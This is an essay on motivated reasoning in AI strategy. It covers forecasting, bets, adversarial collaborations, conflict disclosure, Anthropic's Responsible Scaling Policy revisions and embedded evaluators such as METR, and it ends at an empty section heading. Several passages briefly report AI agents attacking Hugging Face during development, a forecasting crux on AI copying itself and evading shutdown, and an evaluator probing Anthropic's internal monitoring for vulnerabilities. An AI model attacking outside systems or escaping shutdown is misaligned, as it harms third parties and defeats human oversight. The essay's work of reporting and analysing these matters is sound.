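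Forecasters can also choose questions they expect to get right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, publishes and grades its predictions, unlike most commentators. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. Readers can't infer much about skill from either figure without knowing how hard the predictions were. It would help if people who disagree chose the questions together.

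Finally, a policy can be bad even if the forecast behind it was correct. Suppose B does release an equal model within six months, as A's staff predicted. This confirms only their claim about B. A might have used those months to fix a dangerous flaw that B's model didn't have, or B might have agreed to a joint delay if anyone had asked.

### Bets

People who exaggerate in essays often become more careful when someone offers them a bet, because they would lose money if they were wrong. Both sides also have to agree on a rule for resolving the bet, which may be more useful than the money at stake.

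Bets are usually too small to offset an institutional interest. If an employee owns $1 million of shares that would lose 5% of their value in a delay, a $1,000 bet is small compared with the $50,000 loss. The employee might even bet against their real opinion as insurance. Bets on a laboratory's release dates are also flawed because its staff may know the dates or be able to change them.

Conditional bets are awkward because the organizer has to refund everyone if the condition is never met. Alexander gives this as one reason prediction markets have been slow to offer them. The money in a bet on A and B might sit idle for months and then go back to the bettors because A never delayed.

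Someone who bets that humanity will die out can't collect after winning, but the skeptic can pay up front instead. For example, a skeptic might give a worried researcher $1,000 today, and the researcher would promise to return $2,000 in ten years if humanity survives. This bet is also a loan at about 7% a year, so a researcher who thought the danger was small might accept it just to get the cash.

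### Writing down what would make you leave

A critic of Anthropic has asked its employees to register what evidence would cause them to quit. The idea fits the problem Zarkesh described, in which someone saw the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he had left. Companies usually change in small steps, and at each step an employee can find a decent reason to stay.

Suppose an employee had written in 2024, "I will leave if Anthropic drops its promise to pause unilaterally." When the company dropped that promise in February 2026, the employee would have had to resign or explain in writing what had changed. Amodei's argument that the company needed flexibility might have been a good enough explanation. An employee who had written nothing down could have accepted the same argument without noticing that they would once have rejected it.

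The list works best if it names observable events, such as the release of a model that failed one of the company's own safety tests. A condition like "if Anthropic stops caring about safety" doesn't work well, because an employee can always find somebody there who cares. A private list is easy to revise or forget, so the employee is better off giving a dated copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI and will ask about it.

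Automatic resignation may be too strict a rule. Leaving could cost an employee a fortune in shares, which makes it tempting to write conditions that will never be met. Leaving could also do harm if a less careful person took the job. A more realistic promise would be to stop work for a week when one of the events occurs and make the case for leaving to someone outside the company.

People outside the laboratories could do the same. A campaigner for a pause could write down which safety results would make them stop asking for one, and a researcher who refuses to work at Anthropic could write down what the company would have to do to change their mind.

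## Adversarial collaboration between opposed parties

In an adversarial collaboration, a laboratory and its critics have to choose the forecasting question together. Otherwise, each can register forecasts for years without forecasting the same thing. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. These tests have seldom been decisive, but they have often shown what the two sides really disagreed about.

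### The rules

The practice is older than its name. In 1988 the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had published conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals, designed experiments together with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as go-between. Daniel Kahneman later named the method, and in 2001 he, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published rules for it. The main ones are:

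1. **Agree on the disputed claim.** Both sides should accept the wording, so that neither spends a year refuting something the other never said.
2. **State each side's prediction.** Each side also says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
3. **Choose the test together.** Everyone accepts in advance that the first test will probably be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another.
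4. **Appoint a neutral arbiter.** The arbiter records the predictions, settles arguments about the design and controls the data.
5. **Settle publication beforehand.** Both sides sign one article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. If one side walks out, the arbiter may publish with the other and tell readers what happened.

Under these rules, neither side chooses the evidence alone, and neither can easily claim afterwards that it had expected an unwelcome result all along.

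Kahneman and Hertwig tried the rules of adversarial collaboration on their own dispute about the errors people make when judging probabilities, with Mellers as arbiter. At the end they still disagreed about what their results meant.

### Income and happiness

The best-known success also involved Kahneman. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey to argue that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported no such plateau. He had used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed adults how they felt at random moments, and had collected 1.7 million reports.

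Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalyzed the app data together, with Mellers again as the neutral party. They hypothesized that happiness might stop rising with income only for an unhappy minority. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then leveled off. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000.

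Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked at averages. Kahneman and Deaton had asked simple questions about the previous day that most people answered positively, so their survey could hardly distinguish happy people from very happy ones. They had described a real pattern in unhappiness as one in happiness.

Conditions were unusually good for resolving the dispute. It concerned the shape of a curve, and one side already had the data to draw it. Kahneman already had a Nobel Prize, and his salary did not depend on the plateau being real.

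### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a network influence one another, and its supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain is central to this process.

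Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, the experiments and how they would interpret the outcomes. In April 2025 the group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published the results in *Nature*. It had used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people while they looked at images such as faces and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Some of each theory's predictions held, but an important one failed. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers did not find this. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried less information about some features of the images than the workspace theory required.

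Neither side gave up its theory, and the dispute got worse. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains why such tests can disappoint. When theories are very different, an experiment may test one directly while the others need extra assumptions to predict anything. If those predictions fail, the theories' supporters can blame the assumptions. Researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also end up testing something peripheral to the dispute. In AI strategy, a laboratory and its critics might find it easy to agree on a test of coding ability when their real dispute is about what a rival government would do.

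### How often participants change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either. Nobody thought the results supported the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. Isch, Tetlock and Clark knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

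The results of adversarial collaborations suggest that motivated reasoning may survive even under the rules of these projects, though many of the results showed that both sides had been partly right. Bowes (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence on 6,181 people. The paper's subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", would also describe many other adversarial collaborations.

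Twenty-seven of the 29 scholars would take part in another adversarial collaboration, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. But Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard only from those who had finished a collaboration or nearly had, not from anyone who had abandoned one. The survey therefore probably makes the method look more agreeable than it is. Even among these respondents, it clarified disagreements more reliably than it ended them.

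### *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*

The most thorough attempt to apply the method to AI followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's view. Some readers blamed shallow discussion, or thought the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for worrying about AI.

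For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organizers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

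The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant called someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
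|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

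The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the discussions caused only part of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Even at the end, the lowest forecast in the concerned group (2.4%) was higher than the highest among the skeptics (2%).

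Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. Both also agreed that powerful AI was coming this century. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

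### Which cruxes mattered

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the best ones, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. A good crux has to be reasonably uncertain and make a large difference to someone's view. For example, skeptics would have become 13 times as worried if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn little from the question.

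The crux that would bring the two groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The report illustrates this with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both aliases), who started 22.7 percentage points apart.

If METR found these abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the study combined into 22%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore:

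0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The answer to one of the best questions that 22 well-prepared people could find would narrow their disagreement by about one point, or roughly 5%. The whole set of cruxes might explain more, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond if several came true together.

Several popular topics proved useless as cruxes. The typical participant in either group would not have changed their forecast at all if US economic growth averaged 4% through 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Arguing about these topics may therefore not help settle the dispute.

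If countries enforced an international halt to AI capability research for at least six months, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 9%, while the skeptics would barely change theirs. As with LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, the difference doesn't measure the effect of a pause alone.

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this would make no difference to the skeptics. The skeptics would go up to 1% if the typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The organizers think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to have good reasons for changing their minds. That is sensible for each person, but a group can get stuck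 if everyone waits for the others to move first, and in a company those peers may also own stock in the same company.

The study can't show whose forecast was biased. Rosenberg and colleagues cite Kunda and mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason that long discussion produced so little agreement. Superforecasters have a reputation for resisting dramatic predictions, and some of the concerned participants were in the study because a foundation worried about AI had recommended them.

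The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. AI has since solved famous ones. But the skeptics had said that this would hardly affect their view of the danger, so they can admit they were surprised and still be consistent in staying skeptical. They had asked for real demonstrations of dangerous behavior, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to that. It still does not meet the conditions of the METR question, which also requires a finding that AI can escape being shut down.

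### The authors of *AI 2027* and their critics

In July 2025, CSET held a workshop on automating AI research. Some participants saw the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as an extension of ordinary software tools. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised that they couldn't find one.

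The AI as Normal Technology website published a guide with a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of AI 2027. In November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* set out what Larsen, Kapoor and three of their co-authors agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal at all, though they thought it probably would not arrive before 2029. They thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks and yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

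Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, because AI would need slow feedback from the real world to improve. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would speed up dramatically once AI could do all AI research. The two sides also disagreed about whether people could control very advanced AI without first solving alignment.

Their shared policy proposals are the most useful part. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and opposed putting current AI in control of critical systems. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and that companies should tell the public much more about their models' abilities and safety incidents. The two groups have opposite forecasts and opposite reputations to protect, so neither group's interest explains these proposals well.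 Some of the proposals would also burden Carlini's employer, which counts slightly in his favor.

Opponents can agree and still be wrong. Everyone who signed thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year later, AI was producing groundbreaking mathematics. Both groups' caution had seemed more reliable because they shared it, but most other forecasters had made the same mistake.

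The two groups promised to develop measurements that could distinguish between the futures they predicted, but the statement was not a full adversarial collaboration because nobody designed a test or said what would change their mind. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to allow for the training needed before better methods take effect, which made a very fast takeoff less likely. This moved them slightly closer to their critics' view that practical obstacles slow AI down, although nothing shows that the critics caused the change.

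A test would be easier to design now because the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated research in 2027 is hard to reconcile with the case studies on Narayanan and Kapoor's website. The workshop failed to find a near-term disagreement of this kind.

### Whether AI safety needs a long pause

Two people can also look for a crux informally, without an arbiter or an experiment. In 2025 Raymond Arnold, a writer in the AI safety community, did this in an online discussion with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Arnold suspected that making advanced AI safe would take so much philosophical skill that the world might need a pause of 10 to 30 years. He thought even a 15% chance of this made Anthropic's strategy of racing look crazy.

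Greenblatt put the chance at about 5%, but said that even 50% would not really change his strategy. He guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause could cut the risk from about 40% to 20%, and he thought such a pause would be far easier to get than a 20-year one. Arnold conceded that his argument, as he had stated it, wasn't very persuasive.

They also found that Arnold had been combining two claims. The first was that AI safety would need careful conceptual thinking and that Anthropic's leaders might do it badly. The second was that this thinking would take decades. Greenblatt accepted the first claim but doubted the second. Arnold thought the first very likely and the second only moderately likely.

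Greenblatt thought a better crux for explaining Anthropic's behavior was whether AI with unintended goals was likely to be a serious problem at all. He guessed that the company's leaders considered this risk about a fifth as large as he did, and the risk from totalitarian governments about twice as large. Both differences make racing look better. Neither man worked at Anthropic, however, and its leaders weren't part of the conversation.

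The exchange shows why resolving a crux about risk may not resolve a disagreement about strategy. In the simple model of the race argument, someone who values a rival's safe victory at 0.5 should race as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 40%. New evidence could raise that person's risk estimate from 5% to 25% without changing the recommendation, while a move from 38% to 42% would reverse it. Before designing a test, each side should therefore say what result would change its advice, as well as what result would change its probability estimate.

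### Why companies would find it harder

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently argued in public over which limits on AI would work, and each published some data. They did not agree on a test or appoint an arbiter, and several things would make that difficult.

Much of the relevant evidence is secret. Even METR had to accept heavy redactions from Anthropic, and a competitor would see less. An arbiter could examine both companies' data and publish only the conclusion, but outsiders would then have to trust the arbiter.

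Competition law is a second obstacle. The United States and the European Union restrict agreements between rivals, and regulators can object when competitors share sensitive plans. If two companies agreed that the loser of a test would delay its next model, the deal could look like an agreement to limit supply. A joint test of a scientific claim should be much safer legally, especially if each company gives its data only to the arbiter. The companies could then report the result to a government and let it decide whether to require a delay.

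A chief executive would also find it very hard to concede defeat in an adversarial collaboration. A leader of Anthropic who conceded that safety work doesn't require frontier models would be telling employees that a main reason for their work had failed, and investors that the company might slow down. University professors have much less at stake, yet Isch and colleagues found none who admitted being thoroughly wrong. They suggest recruiting people who know a theory well but are not its main champions. For a company, these could be researchers who have never defended its strategy in public.

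### A test of one frontier claim

The claim that safety research needs the strongest models is a good candidate for adversarial collaboration, because researchers can test it without predicting what a foreign government will do. The two sides could agree on this wording: "A safety team whose models were a year behind the frontier would miss most of the useful results that a leading team gets."

Four safety researchers from AI laboratories would defend the claim and four outside critics would dispute it. The arbiter would be an expert in research methods who holds no shares in a laboratory and no grants from either side's supporters. Public science funding would be the best way to pay for the work.

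Each side would nominate 20 safety results from the past two years. Independent judges would choose the 20 most useful without knowing which side had nominated them. A separate team would first repeat each result on the original model, and the arbiter would replace any that failed. The team would then try to get the same results from models at least a year older, with the same time and computing budget. The two sides would agree in advance how close a result had to be to count as the same.

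Suppose the laboratory researchers predict that the older models will reproduce 40% of the results, and the critics predict 70%. They could agree on these consequences:

| Results reproduced on older models | What follows |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | The critics stop saying that a laboratory could fall back a year at little cost to safety research |
| 11 | Nobody wins, and the two sides design another test |
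| 12 or more | The laboratory researchers stop using safety research as a reason to stay within a year of the frontier |

If the results are independent, a side whose prediction is right has nearly a 90% chance of winning and about a 5% chance of losing.

The test would favor the critics somewhat, because it is easier to repeat a discovery than to make one. If the critics won, the laboratory researchers could use their right to propose a second test. In it, pairs of teams might work on the same unsolved problem for six months, with one team in each pair using a current model and the other an older one. Judges would compare the work without knowing which team had which model.

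Neither test would show whether rivals copy a leading company's safety practices, or whether a careful company keeps a careless one from winning. A laboratory that lost the argument about research could still defend its place at the frontier on those grounds, but it would have to find evidence for them.

The arbiter would need laboratories to provide access to models they no longer offer to the public. Access to a few old models would be very easy for a laboratory to provide, so a refusal would suggest that the laboratory expected an unfavorable result, though it would not show that the claim is false.

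## Disclosure, self-questioning, binding commitments and outside review

Registered forecasts and joint tests work only on questions that someone can eventually answer. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model, or a nonprofit deciding whether to campaign for a pause, often faces no such question, or would get the answer too late. Other remedies for bias don't depend on knowing the outcome, and the easiest is for arguers to declare what they stand to gain.

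### Disclosing a conflict

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. But the best-known experiments suggest it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. They gave more biased advice when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

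Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may want to offset the discount they expect clients to apply, or they may feel that warning clients gives them moral license to exaggerate. Suppose an adviser with a secret conflict overstates the value of a jar of coins by $4 and the client believes it. If disclosure leads the adviser to overstate it by $7 and the client to subtract only $2, the client's estimate is $5 too high instead of $4. Disclosure helps only if it increases the client's discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

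Later experiments disagree about how common this is. Cain and Banker note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may limit the harm, but they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Motivated reasoners usually believe what they say, so the encouraging experiments are a poor guide to how well disclosure works for them. Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse.

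In AI strategy, disclosure is most useful when the interest isn't obvious. Most readers already know that Anthropic's employees own shares in the company, so disclosing this adds little. They are much less likely to know that an academic advises a chip maker or that a foundation paid for a report. Disclosing amounts would also help, since a reader might reasonably discount an argument more when it comes from someone with $5 million in shares than from someone with $5,000.

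### Arguing against yourself

People can also try to correct their own reasoning before they publish it. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Students asked to be objective still rated the study they agreed with more highly and came away with more extreme views. Neither effect appeared among students instructed to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

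The first instruction failed, which fits Spamann's finding that reminding law students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Someone who wants to be fair may already feel fair, so the first instruction changes nothing, whereas the second gives them something specific to do.

When a laboratory's policy staff read the AI Futures Project's low estimate of how much time a six-week delay in pretraining would gain, they could ask whether they would have trusted the same model if it had found a gain of the full six weeks. Campaigners for a pause could ask whether they would have doubted the model if it had found that larger gain.

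Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried something similar in 1997 with the motorcycle lawsuit. They had some students list the weaknesses in their own case after learning which side they were on but before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling students about the bias had not reduced it, and neither had having them write an essay arguing the other side's case.

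These are large effects for an exercise that takes a few minutes, but they come from about 50 pairs of students and one lawsuit. The only direct replication of the original lawsuit experiment found a much smaller bias, so the benefit of correcting it is probably smaller too. The students also had a reason to take the exercise seriously because delay cost both sides money, whereas a laboratory that overestimates its own importance may not lose anything for years.

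Listing weaknesses is still worth doing because it takes so little effort. Anthropic's 2023 admission that its work might bias its expectations was candid but general, which makes it closer to the intervention that failed. A useful list would name specific weak points in Anthropic's case for being at the frontier, such as the influence it seems to have had on OpenAI while its own models were weaker.

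### Answering to someone else

Expecting to explain a decision can make people think harder, but also make them better at finding excuses. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs to be well informed, to care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, and to have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move toward its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

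Much of the accountability at AI companies is therefore the wrong kind. An Anthropic employee who analyzes a pause for Amodei already knows his views on pauses. A chief executive who testifies to the Senate can look up each senator's views, and a company that explains a decision in a blog post has already made it. It would be better if the employee learned at the start of the project that three outside experts, chosen at random from a long list, would question the method. The company would spend some time on this and give up some secrecy, but it wouldn't have to follow the experts' advice.

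### Anthropic's promise to pause

A commitment made in advance restricts what people can do even if their reasoning later goes wrong. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the industry's most prominent attempt at such a commitment. It required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

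In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research center GovAI, Williams and Freund show that the promise always had an exception, which later grew.

| Version | Promise | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A rival is about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
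| February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards; publish safety goals and reports on risk | Stronger safeguards only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the promise in version 3. First, it had found capability thresholds much harder to measure than it expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done little about AI safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to put in place. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in its statement to Business Insider.

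Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Many outsiders had understood it that way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

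Williams and Freund started out rather negative about the change and became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They noted that it hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse. The new reports leave Anthropic largely "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

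Version 3 also removed a threshold that might soon have been inconvenient for Anthropic. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy has only a higher threshold, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Later in 2026, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this higher threshold.

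The evidence on whether this was motivated reasoning is mixed. Anthropic's interest in not pausing had grown enormously along with its valuation. Anthropic also writes that it recognized from the start that it would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards by itself, so it could have made the promise in 2023 conditional on its rivals' behavior. But governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and it had discovered a real problem with measuring thresholds, so an unbiased company might have made the same change. If Anthropic's rivals accepted matching limits and it still didn't restore the promise, that would suggest motivated reasoning, because its argument for dropping the promise depends on their refusal.

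### What would have made the promise hold

If a company cares only about money, it will keep a promise when

chance of a penalty for breaking it × size of the penalty > cost of keeping it

If a six-month pause would cost $10 billion and the chance of a penalty for not pausing is one in two, the penalty has to be more than $20 billion to deter a company from breaking its commitment. Anthropic could change its policy at any time, so it faced no legal penalty. The change hurt only its reputation, and its valuation still roughly quadrupled over the next nine months.

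The policy worked while it was fairly easy to follow. Anthropic says that to comply, it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It dropped the promise before reaching the levels where compliance might have required a pause.

Anthropic also changes its scaling policy often. It issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months, then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Some of the later revisions may be minor, but a rule that a company can rewrite every few weeks doesn't bind it much.

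Anthropic could have required that any weakening of the policy have the consent of people without shares and take effect only after a year's notice. Then it couldn't have dropped a rule just as the rule was about to stop it. It could also have let outsiders decide when a model had reached a threshold. A strict promise gives staff a reason to conclude that the model hasn't reached it yet, an incentive that Anthropic cited as a flaw in its old policy, according to Williams and Freund. The promise might have kept motivated reasoning out of the decision to pause but moved it into the measurements.

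A law would be stronger than any of these measures because the company couldn't repeal it and it would also bind rivals, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for backing out. California, New York and the European Union already require safety frameworks that draw on the one Anthropic invented, though this is much weaker than requiring a pause. Williams and Freund argue that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. It has since done so, with its legislative proposal in June and Amodei's essays on pacing.

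### Evaluators inside the companies

In February Anthropic argued that broad outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organizations could do it. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish. It can redact evidence, though, as it did with METR's report on Anthropic's research speedup. METR could at least tell readers when a finding depended on evidence they weren't allowed to see.

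That right is valuable because if a company could redact secretly, readers would have to suspect every favorable report. When redactions are disclosed, readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. To decide whether to trust those conclusions, they also need to know who pays the evaluators.

METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier laboratories. It does accept large numbers of free tokens for the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive to use.

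Accenture, a consulting firm, is a much weaker case. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the firm's evaluations directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture doesn't meet that condition, and it is hard to see how it meets Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company.

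In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has about 35 employees and has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it wants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through RAND to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that the money was always meant for METR.

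The objection that METR lacks power is correct, because it can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, and six evaluators among 5,300 employees can't watch very much. The objection that METR lacks independence is only partly convincing, because it has published things Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, such as its estimate of the research speedup. In March, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A friendly evaluator can be useful if it is competent and free to publish.

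METR's staff could also be biased in the other direction. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR and warned that humanity may not survive the arrival of superintelligence. People who are that worried are more likely to apply for such jobs. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. The best protection is to have several evaluators with different backgrounds and let them disagree in public. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also ask for this, and they include Kokotajlo and Narayanan, whose forecasts are about as far apart as any in the field.

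OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its work. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo's six-person team has four months. If an OpenAI employee tells them something, they can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which makes the restriction less harmful. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a large financial incentive to soften its criticism.

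Evaluators also benefit from demand for evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests just before release come too late to catch incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and mentioned that Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument supports Apollo's interests, but it is easy to check because the agents attacked Hugging Face during development.

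Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that auditors normally compare a company's records with settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that if evaluators have to rely on their own judgment, the evidence itself should be public so that others can challenge it. Cotra works at METR, which would have more influence if people simply trusted its judgment, so her argument goes somewhat against her employer's interest.

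### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

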